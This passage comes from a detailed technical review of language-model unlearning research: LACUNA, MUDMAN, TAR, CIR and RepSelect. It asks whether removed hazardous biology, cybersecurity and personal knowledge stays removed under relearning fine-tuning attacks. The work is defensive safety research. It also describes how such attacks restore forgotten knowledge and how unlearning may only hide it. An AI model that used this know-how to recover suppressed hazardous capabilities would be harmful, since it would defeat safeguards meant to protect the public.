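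On phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. MemFlex also leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. In one driver's licence test, SimNPO and the oracle leaked the same people's details. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some people's details are hard to unlearn.

The amount of forgetting before the attack may explain part of this pattern. In the smaller model, 17.7% of the email tokens were still correct after SimNPO, compared with 1.6% after the oracle, so SimNPO started the attack at a disadvantage. For driver's licences, the figures were 0.9% and 0.1%. For phone numbers, SimNPO had forgotten more, with 1.7% of tokens still correct compared with 6.3% after the oracle. The larger model had the same pattern. But the two methods differed by less than one point in extraction strength on email addresses.

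### LACUNA lacks the control that would isolate location

The oracle and SimNPO differ in more than where they change the model. The oracle uses gradient difference and SimNPO uses its own loss. To separate location from loss, Boglioni and colleagues would have had to run gradient difference without a mask, or with a random mask of the same size. They ran neither. (They did apply the other methods to a model without knowledge planted in the masked weights, but only as a reference for calculating precision.)

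The settings also differ. In the smaller model, the oracle's retain loss had one fifth the weight of its forget loss, while SimNPO's had one three-hundredth. This could partly explain why the oracle preserved other abilities better. In the larger model, where the settings were closer, SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points and the oracle by at most 1.5. General damage often makes unlearning look more robust, so here it should have favoured SimNPO. That makes the oracle's lower leakage on email addresses somewhat more convincing, but it still doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the loss.

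The attack may favour the oracle. It trains small add-on matrices in the last two layers and leaves the rest of the network frozen. None of the forget masks include those layers, so the oracle could not change them, whereas SimNPO could. If SimNPO had hidden some email addresses by changing the last two layers, this attack could easily undo the change. A random mask that also left out those layers might resist the attack as well as the oracle did. Fine-tuning every weight would be a harder test for both methods.

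### Why the two studies can both be right

Lee and colleagues found no advantage for the true location, while Boglioni and colleagues concluded that precise unlearning is more robust. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Lee and colleagues measured the side effects of forgetting and Boglioni and colleagues measured how much of the forgotten knowledge came back. If changes to other weights can cancel a fact without removing it, location may matter little for forgetting but a lot for relearning. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers, unlearning in the wrong half of the network also seemed to work until retraining brought the facts back.

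LACUNA's oracle also protects retained facts better than Lee and colleagues' does. Its mask leaves out the weights that store details about the people to be retained, so unlearning can't overwrite those details directly. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model had learned about the retained authors using all its weights, including those that later received the forget set, so training only the oracle vectors could damage retained knowledge about as much as training random ones.

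Retain data could matter too. LACUNA's oracle trains on the retain set during unlearning, which can repair damage as it occurs. Lee and colleagues used losses with only a forget term, which don't limit damage from either choice of vectors. Adding a retain term might have helped their oracle more than the random vectors, or helped both equally.

The effect of the size of the units is less clear. Lee and colleagues changed whole value vectors, while LACUNA's oracle changes scattered single weights, but in both cases many nearby weights could cancel a planted change.

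LACUNA's masks and models are public, so other researchers could run the missing experiment. They would run gradient difference with the oracle mask, with random masks in the same layers, and with no mask, stopping each run at the same level of forgetting and disruption. They would then attack all the weights to test whether restricting unlearning to the true location makes forgetting last.

### Planted knowledge may be easier to remove

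Even if unlearning clearly worked better when given the true location, that result might not apply to knowledge from ordinary training, which can use any weight. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models that learned the forget set with all their weights. They chose to plant it in 10% of the value vectors because the model then learned it about as well as with all its weights. Boglioni and colleagues also accept that knowledge may not be very localised in ordinary models. Their models memorised fewer details with masks than without them, so confining knowledge to a small part of the network limits learning.

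Planted facts could also be easier to remove because they are learned late in training. Lee and colleagues added the forget set at the end, and Deeb and Roger found that facts from late fine-tuning were much easier to remove than facts from the original training. LACUNA is somewhat more realistic because it mixes the personal details with billions of tokens of general text, but it also adds them after most of the original training.

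This difference weakens positive results more than negative ones. If using the true location doesn't improve the trade-off even when all the new knowledge is in a known tenth of the value vectors, there is little reason to expect it to help when the knowledge is spread more widely. But an oracle that did resist relearning would show only what is possible in a model that stores the knowledge in a compact location.

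Some evidence suggests that natural knowledge can have such a location. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu et al., 2025) identified value vectors tied to hundreds of specific concepts in two open language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly stopped the model from using them. Directly deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. But the benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers could find a vector, and knowledge spread over many vectors may behave differently.

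## Which changes to the gradient helped, and which did not, when tested side by side?

Researchers rarely know where a model stores what they want to remove, but they can test which ways of choosing and changing weights make forgetting last. Most papers compare one new method with a few older ones. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried dozens of changes in a common setup and also describe the ones that failed. They combined the successful changes into MUDMAN (Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking And Normalization). Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a post about the same experiments, conclude that backpropagation identified the weights to change better than any of the alternatives did.

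### How the comparison worked

Sondej and colleagues tried to remove either the ability to write Python or knowledge of molecular biology from three language models: Pythia (14 million weights), SmolLM (135 million) and Llama 3.2 (about one billion). For Python, they stripped the comments from the code so that the models would not unlearn English, and they used Wikipedia text as the retain set. For biology, they took the forget and retain sets from the Pile, a large collection of training text.

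Each trial used a fixed amount of computation for unlearning, then applied a fixed relearning attack on text of the removed kind. An automatic search then picked new settings, such as learning rates, to maximize the forget loss after the attack. It rejected any trial in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05. The search ran 800 trials per method on the smallest model and 500 on each of the others. The reported score is the average of the last 30 valid trials.

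Every method in the main comparison got the same amount of tuning and the same allowance for disruption, which is rare in this literature. Averaging many trials also avoids reporting one lucky run. But the trials come from a single search and have similar settings, so their spread probably understates how much the result would vary if the search were rerun.

The runs were very short. On Llama, unlearning was limited to 120 forward and backward passes, and relearning to another 120. MUDMAN uses five passes per round, so it ran for about 24 rounds. If each step of the relearning attack takes one forward and one backward pass, the attack ran for about 60 steps.

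A final experiment measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions instead of the forget loss. It used only Llama, because the smaller models did no better than guessing, and it had longer runs but only 300 trials per method. The limit was a drop of one percentage point on MMLU, leaving out biology and health. (An appendix describes a limit on the retain loss instead.)

### Disruption masking

The most helpful change was a mask based on signs. If $u_i$ is the unlearning gradient of a weight and $r_i$ its retain gradient, MUDMAN replaces $u_i$ with

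$$\tilde u_i=\begin{cases}u_i&\text{if }\operatorname{sign}(u_i)=\operatorname{sign}(r_i)\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training lowers both losses, so if their gradients have the same sign for a weight, the same small change to that weight lowers both. If the signs differ, changing the weight to unlearn would damage retained performance, so the mask blocks the update. SalUn computes its mask once from the forget gradient, but this mask uses both gradients and changes at every step.

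The retain gradient of a single batch is noisy, so MUDMAN takes the signs from a running average over many batches. Sondej and colleagues also tried averaging the unlearning gradient, but this used much more memory and did not help. They conclude that a method must accurately identify the weights whose changes would disrupt retained performance, but can be less accurate about which weights matter to the forget set.

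A-GEM, a technique for teaching a model new tasks without damaging old ones, handles the same conflict by projection. It removes the part of the update that lies along the retain gradient:

$$u'=u-\frac{u\cdot r}{r\cdot r}\,r.$$

Suppose four weights have the unlearning gradient $(0.8,-0.5,0.3,-0.2)$ and the retain gradient $(-0.6,-0.1,0.2,0.4)$. Then $u\cdot r=-0.45$ and $r\cdot r=0.57$, so A-GEM adds 0.79 times the retain gradient to the update. The last two columns give the first-order effect of a step with learning rate $\eta$:

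| Gradient used | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Unlearning loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.8 | -0.5 | 0.3 | -0.2 | $-1.02\eta$ | $+0.45\eta$ |
| Disruption masking | 0 | -0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | $-0.34\eta$ | $-0.11\eta$ |
| A-GEM | 0.33 | -0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 | $-0.66\eta$ | 0 |

Sondej, Yang and Windys found that masking worked better than A-GEM in practice, although A-GEM looks better by this calculation because it forgets almost twice as much per step and leaves the retain loss unchanged. They found that A-GEM helped but did not go far enough, and they give no figures for the comparison.

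One possible reason is that A-GEM offsets harm through some weights with benefits through others. It still moves the first weight in the harmful direction. For a retained text whose loss depends only on that weight, with gradient $(-0.6,0,0,0)$, the A-GEM step raises the loss by $0.20\eta$, while the masked step leaves it unchanged. The retain gradient is an average over many texts, so harm and benefit that cancel on average may not cancel for a single text. Masking can also harm individual texts whose gradients differ in sign from the average, but it does not rely on one weight to make up for another.

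The signs agree for about half of the weights, so disruption masking freezes the other half at each step. Sondej and colleagues did not compare it with a random mask of the same size. A random mask would reduce forgetting and damage by about the same proportion, much as a lower learning rate would, and Sondej and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the unmasked version. The missing control therefore matters less here than for SalUn, though it would still have been useful.

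### The same mask on image classifiers

Dine, Furon and Faure independently derived the same rule in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025). They treat unlearning as minimising one loss without letting another rise. At the best solution, no weight can have nonzero gradients of the same sign for both losses, because changing it slightly would lower both. Until then, the safe weights to change are those with matching signs.

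They added the mask to several unlearning methods for image classifiers. The table shows two tests in which the model had to forget a random 10% of its training images, one on CIFAR-10 and one on photographs of house numbers. The gap is the model's accuracy on the forget set minus a retrained model's accuracy on the same set, so the ideal value is 0.

| Mask | Random relabelling: gap | Accuracy on new images | Gradient difference: gap | Accuracy on new images |
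|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 92.8% | 3.1 | 94.8% |
| SalUn's mask | 4.7 | 92.8% | 2.7 | 94.5% |
| Matching signs | 2.3 | 92.2% | -46.1 | 76.0% |
| Weighted by confidence | 0.4 | 91.7% | 0.1 | 93.4% |

The sign mask improved random relabelling but ruined gradient difference. Dine and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the signs of two gradients can agree on one batch and disagree on the full dataset. Their remedy, in the last row, multiplies each entry of the update by the estimated probability that the true signs agree,

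$$f_i=\phi^u_i\phi^r_i+(1-\phi^u_i)(1-\phi^r_i).$$

Here $\phi^u_i$ is the probability that the true unlearning gradient of weight $i$ is positive, and $\phi^r_i$ is the same probability for the retain gradient. If one of these is 0.999 and the other is 0.58, then $f_i$ is about 0.58, which is little better than chance. For about half of the weights in one of the networks tested, the probability was close to one half.

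Their mask may also have failed because it blocks both the unlearning update and the retain update wherever the signs differ, so training on the retain set can no longer repair those weights. MUDMAN masks only the unlearning gradient and applies the retain gradient everywhere. Its running average also reduces the noise in the retain gradient. The results on classifiers are therefore a reason to be careful about how the mask is implemented. Dine and colleagues did not test relearning, so the results don't show whether the mask improves robustness.

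### Training against a simulated attacker

Meta-learning methods prepare for a relearning attack by running small attacks during unlearning. The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed in two stages. First, they apply an ordinary unlearning method. Then they repeat these steps, 750 times for hazardous knowledge:

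1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Compute the unlearning gradient on the attacked copy.
3. Apply this gradient to the original model, along with a retain gradient.

An exact gradient would account for how changing the original weights $\theta$ alters every step of the attack. TAR avoids this calculation by writing the attacked weights as $\theta+\Delta$ and treating $\Delta$ as a constant. Any change in $\theta$ then changes the attacked weights by the same amount, so the gradient computed at the attacked weights can be applied directly to $\theta$.

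Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after an attack averaged 35%, compared with 61% for the next best method and 70.5% for the original model. But TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67% to 55%, and the drop averaged 10.6 points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions. TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained small add-on matrices or used learning rates unlike those in training.

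MUDMAN keeps the basic idea but trains one adversary over several rounds. The adversary starts as a copy of the main model. In each round, it takes one training step on forget text and supplies an unlearning gradient for the main model. Every few rounds, MUDMAN replaces the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model. In early experiments, this worked better than finishing a whole attack before each update.

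Sondej and colleagues suggest that meta-learning helps because ordinary unlearning makes harmful circuits dormant before it has erased them. If a neuron outputs zero on forget text, for example, its outgoing weights get no gradient, so backpropagation can no longer locate them, even though they still hold whatever the neuron contributed before. Training the adversary reactivates these circuits, so the next unlearning gradient can reach them.

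Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They computed the unlearning gradient once, on the original model, where all the circuits were still active, and kept applying it with disruption masking. This worked about as well as meta-learning at first but later fell behind, apparently because the stored gradient had become outdated. Any stored gradient becomes outdated as the weights move, though, so the experiment doesn't confirm that dormant circuits are the reason.

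In the MUDMAN experiments, meta-learning did not help at all with removing a tendency towards cruelty, using answers about animal abuse as the forget set. Disruption masking helped a little, and the choice of loss mattered most. In the later *RepSelect* experiments, Sondej and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern when they trained a small add-on to bring out the unwanted behaviour before computing the unlearning gradient. Leaving out the add-on made no difference on WMDP but removed 14% to 66% of the benefit on animal abuse, flattery and facts about real people. This simulated attacker is much simpler than MUDMAN's, so the results don't directly conflict, but they make it hard to predict when simulating an attacker will help.

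### Normalising the gradient

The unlearning gradient became much smaller late in unlearning, which slowed further forgetting. MUDMAN therefore divides it by its norm over all the trained modules, so that the strength of the update stays constant. Sondej and colleagues compared several versions on the 14-million-weight model with Python as the forget set:

| Normalisation | Forget loss after relearning | Standard error |
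|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 0.14 |
| Each module separately | 7.61 | 0.48 |
| All modules together, after masking | 7.60 | 0.49 |
| All modules together, before masking | 8.51 | 0.55 |

A loss of 4.80 corresponds to choosing at random among about 120 tokens, and a loss of 8.51 to choosing among about 5,000. All three versions of normalisation made a large difference in this test, but their results are too close to rank. Sondej and colleagues chose the last because it was the simplest to implement.

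The order of normalising and masking affects how far the model moves. In the example with four weights, normalising after masking would stretch the two remaining entries to $(-0.86, 0.51)$, so the step would always have length 1. Normalising first leaves them at about $(-0.50, 0.30)$, a step of length 0.58. With this order, the model takes smaller steps when unlearning conflicts more with retained performance.

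### Which layers to train

MUDMAN changes only some of the network's matrices. The most consistent choice was the matrix of the neurons' incoming weights in each feed-forward layer or, in models with two such matrices, the one that gates the neurons. Changing the matrix of outgoing weights, or the query and key matrices that decide which tokens to attend to, caused a lot of disruption and contributed little to forgetting. Changing fewer matrices also saves memory, because MUDMAN stores three extra numbers for each weight it may change.

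Sondej and colleagues think this choice works best because incoming weights can switch neurons off. A silent neuron's outgoing weights get no gradient, and neither do its incoming weights if the activation function is flat at that point. Fine-tuning then cannot turn the neuron back on. (The activation functions in these models are smooth, so the gradients become very small but not exactly zero.)

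If this explanation is right, part of MUDMAN's robustness may come from hiding knowledge where fine-tuning can't easily reach it. An inactive neuron can keep its outgoing weights intact, and changes in earlier layers might make it active again. Measuring the loss after fine-tuning does not show whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden.

### How much each part contributed

The full MUDMAN method beat TAR in every setting. Sondej and colleagues report a 40% improvement but don't explain how they calculated it. They then removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the search. Disruption masking made the biggest difference and accounted for most of the advantage over TAR.

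The other two parts, meta-learning and normalisation, helped less consistently. Removing either one usually made results worse, but in some settings the reduced method matched the full one or beat it by a margin within the noise. On WMDP, however, all three parts clearly helped. The searches behind the loss comparisons used a slightly different algorithm, which moved the adversary a little towards the main model at each step. This adjustment was later dropped because it was unreliable across datasets, although removing it had greatly worsened one result on Python.

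The comparison used a version of TAR adapted to match MUDMAN's setup. It had a single training loop and left out TAR's first stage, which Tamirisa and colleagues had found crucial for keeping accuracy on hazardous questions low before an attack. The original TAR also lowered MMLU accuracy by about ten times as much as the WMDP experiment allowed. The comparison is good evidence that masking improves meta-learning when little disruption is acceptable, but it doesn't show that MUDMAN would beat the original TAR if a larger drop in MMLU accuracy were allowed.

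### The changes that failed

Sondej and colleagues tested most of the other ideas only on the smallest model, with Python as the forget set. Some did worse than a simpler alternative, and others made no difference.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Deleting neurons that are active on forget text but not on retained text | Much worse than deleting single weights |
| Deleting single weights according to an importance score | Worse than training with backpropagation |
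| Damping the gradients that an attacker would use | Worse than training with backpropagation |
| Adding up absolute retain gradients to decide what to mask | Worse than disruption masking |
| Using a small add-on as the adversary instead of a full copy | Worse overall, sometimes competitive |
| Fading backpropagation, to favour nearby effects | No better than ordinary backpropagation |
| Favouring weights on which several gradients agree | No better than adding the gradients |
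| Training several adversaries | No better than one, for the same computation |
| Tuning the percentage of weights to change | No clear gain, with a best value of about 50% |
| Penalising changes in activations on retained text | No better than the ordinary retain loss |

They list two more ideas among the failures, without reporting a separate result for either: allowing only updates that shrink weights, and allowing only updates that shrink activations. They hoped shrinking would erase a capability, whereas ordinary updates might mask it with something else. But they note that a newly initialised network has many large weights and no capabilities, so a weight's size is a poor guide to what it stores.

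Fine-tuning cannot change a matrix whose input activations or output gradients are zero. Two damping approaches tried to use this fact, one by suppressing the activations passed between layers and the other by adjusting feed-forward weights so that little gradient would flow back through them. Although both aim directly at robustness, simply training the model to forget worked better than either.

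Fading backpropagation showed no sign of helping. It scales down the gradient that each feed-forward layer passes back to earlier layers, but leaves the direct path through the network unchanged. This should concentrate unlearning on weights that affect the answer directly, and do less to disable later parts of the network.

Weight consensus, a test of agreement between gradients, raises each gradient to a power before adding them up. Suppose three batches give one weight the gradients 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another weight 0.5, -0.1 and -0.1, so that both add up to 0.3. Taking square roots first, and keeping the signs, gives 0.95 for the first weight and only 0.07 for the second, so the method favours the weight on which the batches agree. When allowed to choose the power, the search settled near 1, which is ordinary addition.

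Summing the absolute values of retain gradients stops those with opposite signs from cancelling, much as squaring does in Fisher information. But it also treats changes that would improve retained performance as harmful. Giving these improvements less weight, so that they neither cancelled the harm nor counted as harm, worked much better than absolute values. Disruption masking did better than both, even though it allows gradients to cancel.

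One loss that is not part of MUDMAN lowers only the correct token's raw score, relative to the average of all the scores. It sometimes beat the standard losses but was unreliable across datasets.

### Does backpropagation find the weights best?

The deletion results are the main evidence that backpropagation locates weights best. Sondej and colleagues gave each weight an importance score by multiplying the activation before it by the activation after it. For the weight connecting input $j$ to output $i$, this score is roughly $a_j y_i$, while the gradient is the sum of $g_i a_j$ over tokens. The score differs from the gradient only in using the output's activation, $y_i$, instead of its effect on the loss, $g_i$, so it makes sense that the gradient did better.

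Deleting weights chosen by this score was "dramatically better" than deleting neurons, which suggests that whole neurons are too coarse a unit. A neuron that responds to Python may also help process other text, and deleting it removes all of its functions.

The comparison with backpropagation changes both how weights are selected and how they are edited. The deletion methods select weights by activation and set them to zero, while gradient training selects them by their gradients and moves each one by a suitable amount, in a suitable direction, over many steps. A deletion method could find the right weights and still perform worse because zero is the wrong value for them. Testing localisation alone would require training the weights chosen by activation with the unlearning gradient, then doing the same with equally many weights chosen by gradient size.

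In other work, deletion did better. The pruning method of Chen and colleagues resisted most relearning attacks better than gradient-based unlearning did. It is safer to conclude only that backpropagation beat these particular deletion rules at removing Python from a very small model. Sondej and colleagues also warn that they tested most of the ideas in isolation, often without meta-learning, so some might work in combination.

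### How strong was the attack?

All the results depend on a single kind of attack, fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. Because this moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, it is particularly poor at reactivating neurons that unlearning has switched off. AdamW, which enlarges gradients that are consistently small, might reactivate these neurons sooner. Sondej and colleagues also tried attacking with small add-on matrices but stopped because the results were too unpredictable for comparing methods.

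The attacker also trained on text of the same kind as the forget set, so the attack may have retaught the model some of the material. The paper recommends Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts to settle whether its method removes knowledge.

The limit on disruption was also loose. It allowed the retain loss to rise by 0.05, which is 1.7% if the loss starts at 3. Sondej and Yang later found that most forgetting was reversible when the increase exceeded 0.1%.

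A reader of the progress report, whom a reply identifies as Deeb's co-author, asked for relearning curves, since MUDMAN's advantage might disappear with longer training. The reader also found the WMDP results surprisingly weak for a model whose loss on biology text had risen so much, and expected meta-learning methods to be weak against attacks not used in training. According to the reply, the drop in WMDP accuracy was indeed underwhelming, because the method had limited selectivity and the biology texts overlapped little with the WMDP questions. The reply also said that meta-learning had seemed to work against other attacks, though this had not been checked rigorously. TAR's uneven results against unfamiliar attacks give some support to the reader's concern about meta-learning.

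Sondej and Yang later dropped meta-learning and the mask on individual weights but kept the normalisation. They had found that the mask missed some disruption, and that filtering the activations and output gradients removed it more accurately.

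## Why might removing shared directions from the gradient make forgetting last?

Unlearning one fact can damage many others. Using Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, Sondej and Yang estimated that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakens the Paris fact itself. They computed the weight gradient for each fact in one forward and backward pass and took the cosine between the two gradients, but did not run unlearning. By the same measure, the Paris fact overlapped 54% with its German translation, 16% with the Russian one and 4% with the Portuguese one. The update therefore overlaps far more with a different fact in the same wording than with the same fact in Portuguese.

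The proposed explanation is that most of the activation just before the answer represents general information, such as what a capital is or that an answer should follow the word "is". Damaging any of this information makes "Paris" less likely, but it also worsens the model's predictions on other sentences that depend on it.

### How a shared direction lets an attacker undo unlearning

Suppose a layer's input activation is $3s+u$ for the Paris fact and $3s+v$ for the Madrid fact, where $s$, $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The direction $s$ stands for everything the two sentences share. The cosine between the activations is

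$$\frac{(3s+u)\cdot(3s+v)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=\frac{9}{10}=0.9.$$

Projecting out $s$ leaves $u$ and $v$, whose cosine is 0. A single token's update is an outer product, so the cosine between two updates is the cosine between their output gradients times the cosine between their activations. If the output gradients have a cosine of 0.93, the cosine between the updates is 0.84 before the projection and 0 after it.

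In the same example, fine-tuning on Madrid can undo most of the forgetting on Paris. Suppose ordinary unlearning adds $d\,(3s+u)^{\top}$ to the weight matrix, where $d$ is some output direction. The layer's output then shifts by $10d$ on Paris and by $9d$ on Madrid. An attacker who fine-tunes on Madrid until its output is back to normal adds $-0.9\,d\,(3s+v)^{\top}$. This also moves the Paris output back by $8.1d$, which is 81% of its original shift, although the attacker never trained on Paris.

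If unlearning adds $10\,d\,u^{\top}$ instead, the Paris output shifts by the same $10d$ but the Madrid output doesn't change, so training on Madrid has no error to correct. But the update must be about three times as large. The example also assumes that the fact has a direction of its own and that someone can tell $s$ from $u$, which is the hard part in a real model.

### Why rows and columns work better than single weights

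Sondej and Yang first looked for the harmful part of the update among single weights. They took the Paris update for one weight matrix and measured how much of it also unlearned a paraphrase ("France's capital is Paris"), which they wanted, and how much weakened the Madrid fact, which they didn't. They used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to decide what to block. When they blocked single weights, the remaining disruption was 33% of the wanted effect. Blocking whole rows and columns reduced it to 5%.

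The difference arises because the update is an outer product. An input that is active in every sentence about capitals affects a whole column of weights, but the output gradient determines which of those weights change most, and it varies between facts. Suppose the column's gradient entries are $(0.5, 0, -0.4)$ for Rome and $(0.1, 0.6, -0.3)$ for Madrid. A mask based on Rome blocks changes to the first and third weights but misses the second, which causes most of the damage to Madrid. Blocking the whole column prevents changes to all three.

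This is one example in one small model, and it didn't include a relearning attack. The RepSelect paper repeats it as evidence that filtering in activation space is more selective than projecting weight updates, the method A-GEM uses. But the example compares two masks, so it doesn't show how A-GEM's projection would have performed.

Whole rows and columns are still too coarse, because a network can represent several things with overlapping sets of neurons (superposition). If the shared direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the specific one is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, setting either entry of an activation to zero removes part of both. A projection can remove the first direction and leave the second intact. Xiao, Mo and colleagues make the same objection to importance scores for single weights in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, and use the geometry of a model's representations to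 guide unlearning instead.

### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

An early version of the idea appears in a reply under *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, which describes removing irrelevant representations from the activations before computing the gradients. Sondej and Yang developed it into Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). They assume that directions common to many of the forget texts are irrelevant to any one fact, and find them with principal component analysis, which lists the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each feed-forward matrix that CIR trains, the method works as follows:

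1. Run the forget texts through the model forwards and backwards, and store the input activations and output gradients at every token.
2. Compute the mean and the principal components of the activations, and do the same for the output gradients.
3. Go through the forget texts again. From each activation $a$, remove the part along the mean direction $\hat m$ and then the parts along the top 24 components $p_i$:

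$$a'=a-(a\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m,\qquad \tilde a=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i.$$

4. Filter each output gradient in the same way, with 36 components, to get $\tilde g$.
5. Update the matrix with $\sum_t\tilde g_t\,\tilde a_t^{\top}$ in place of $\sum_t g_t\,a_t^{\top}$, and optionally take a training step on retained text.
6. Recompute the components after each pass, because they drift as the weights change.

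The filter works with any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang pair it with one that pushes the feed-forward layers' outputs on forget text until they are perpendicular to their original values. This loss adapts Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that does the same to the network's running total of layer outputs.

One of their hyperparameter searches separates the filter's effect from the loss's. They allowed 0.5% disruption, used no retain training, and unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity questions in layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. After a relearning attack, accuracy was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone, 43.7% with the CIR filter added, and 37.4% with CIR and the new loss. The filter therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 19.8-point difference.

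### How firm is the 0.1% limit?

Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% limit by trial and error. It was the highest limit below which forgetting survived relearning in their 50 runs, so it may not apply elsewhere. Raising CIR's limit to 1% produced little extra robustness, which fits the pattern. Accuracy was already close to guessing and had little room to fall further, but the probability of generating the hazardous answer kept falling, so unlearning had not stopped.

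The main comparison gave Circuit Breakers and gradient difference the looser limit of 3%. CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the better of these two methods on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. The abstract of the workshop version by Sondej and Yang gives ratios of 30 and 6. These ratios are unstable because the older methods barely lowered accuracy, so a change of a fraction of a point can double them.

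The test was also small, with only about 22 biology questions and 33 cybersecurity questions held out from the attack. Without retain training, accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, so CIR's filter did not provide all of the robustness.

### RepSelect

RepSelect, by Sondej and colleagues, makes the filter softer and performs unlearning in a single step. It also removes the need to store activations, because the accumulated weight gradient already contains the information. Singular value decomposition writes this gradient as

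$$G=\sum_i\lambda_i\,w_i\,v_i^{\top},$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions, the $w_i$ are perpendicular output directions, and the singular value $\lambda_i$ gives the strength of each pair. On Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 input directions found this way overlapped 65% with the top 50 principal components of the activations.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter, a set of small add-on matrices, on the forget set for one pass, so that the model openly shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.
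2. With the adapter active, add up the unlearning gradient over the whole forget set without changing the original weights. Then discard the adapter.
3. For each matrix, find the top 512 pairs of directions and shrink the gradient along them on both the input and the output side. The input side becomes

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 singular values.

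4. Apply the filtered gradient once, at a strength that keeps disruption within the limit.

Filtering either side multiplies a pair's strength by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$. If the singular values are 10, 4 and 2, filtering one side makes all three equal to 2. Filtering both sides makes them 0.4, 1 and 2, so the strongest pair in the original gradient becomes the weakest in the update.

The ablations support most of these choices. Without the filter, the model barely unlearned anything before reaching the disruption limit. Filtering both sides worked better than filtering one, and any number of directions from 128 to 1,024 worked about equally well. Several passes with repeated updates were not consistently better than the single step.

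### Do attackers and unlearning methods change the same directions?

To test their explanation, Sondej and colleagues computed the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's layer 10 activations on WMDP biology text. They then measured how much of each weight update fell in the top 50 components. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attack, 33% to 41% for the older unlearning methods they analysed, and about 6% for RepSelect. On Qwen 3.5 9B, it was 50% to 62% for the attack and the older methods, and about 4% for RepSelect.

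These are shares of the part of each update that lies within the roughly 400 directions analysed, not of the whole update. An update spread evenly over 400 directions would have 12.5% in any 50 of them. The low figure for RepSelect mostly confirms that its filter works as designed. The overlap between the older methods and the attacker is more informative, though it doesn't prove that the attacker reverses the same changes.

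A more direct test restricted the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time and then attacked the model. Updates in the weaker bands generally caused more forgetting within the disruption limit, and the attack reversed less of it. In one case, where the goal was to remove answers about animal abuse from Qwen, updates in the stronger bands caused more forgetting at first, but the attack reversed more of it.

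Sondej and colleagues describe the strong directions as shared and the weak ones as specific to the forget set. Their measurements on Llama complicate this:

| Directions, strongest first | Share of variance on forget text | Share on retained biology text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
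| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

The strongest directions are the most specific to the forget set by ratio, probably because they represent its general topic. Some correspond to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks". But each of the first ten also carries about 13 times as much retained variance as each of the last hundred, so changing the weights along the weak directions does less damage to retained text, even though those directions are not especially specific to the forget set.

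This reading also fits the version that Sondej and colleagues now recommend, which they did not use in their main experiments. It takes the directions from the retain gradient and divides by the squared singular values. Within the top directions, this approximates

$$\Delta W\propto\Sigma_g^{-1}\,G\,\Sigma_a^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices of activations and output gradients on retained text. It is the step that raises the forget loss most for a given effect on the retain loss. With the adapter turned off, this version did better on facts about real people, animal abuse and flattery with all three models, and about equally well on WMDP. For facts about real people in Qwen, answer probability after the attack was 23.8%, compared with 37.5% when they took the directions from the forget gradient.

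The formula is essentially the one McKinney and colleagues used for Gauss-Newton unlearning, which caused little disruption but did not last. Training on harmless biology papers brought the knowledge back in their models, while training on biology web text barely brought it back in RepSelect's models. The studies used different losses, disruption limits and attacks, and RepSelect's experiments did not include Gauss-Newton unlearning, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Avoiding directions that matter to retained text is not enough to guarantee that forgetting lasts.

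### How much stayed forgotten

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods on three models and five datasets, with the same disruption limit for every method. The datasets cover hazardous biology and cybersecurity, facts about real people, animal abuse and flattery. For each method, they ran 30 trials to find the settings that gave the lowest answer probability after a relearning attack, and reported the average of the best ten. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method, with a median of 10. It also did clearly better when they compared the median trials.

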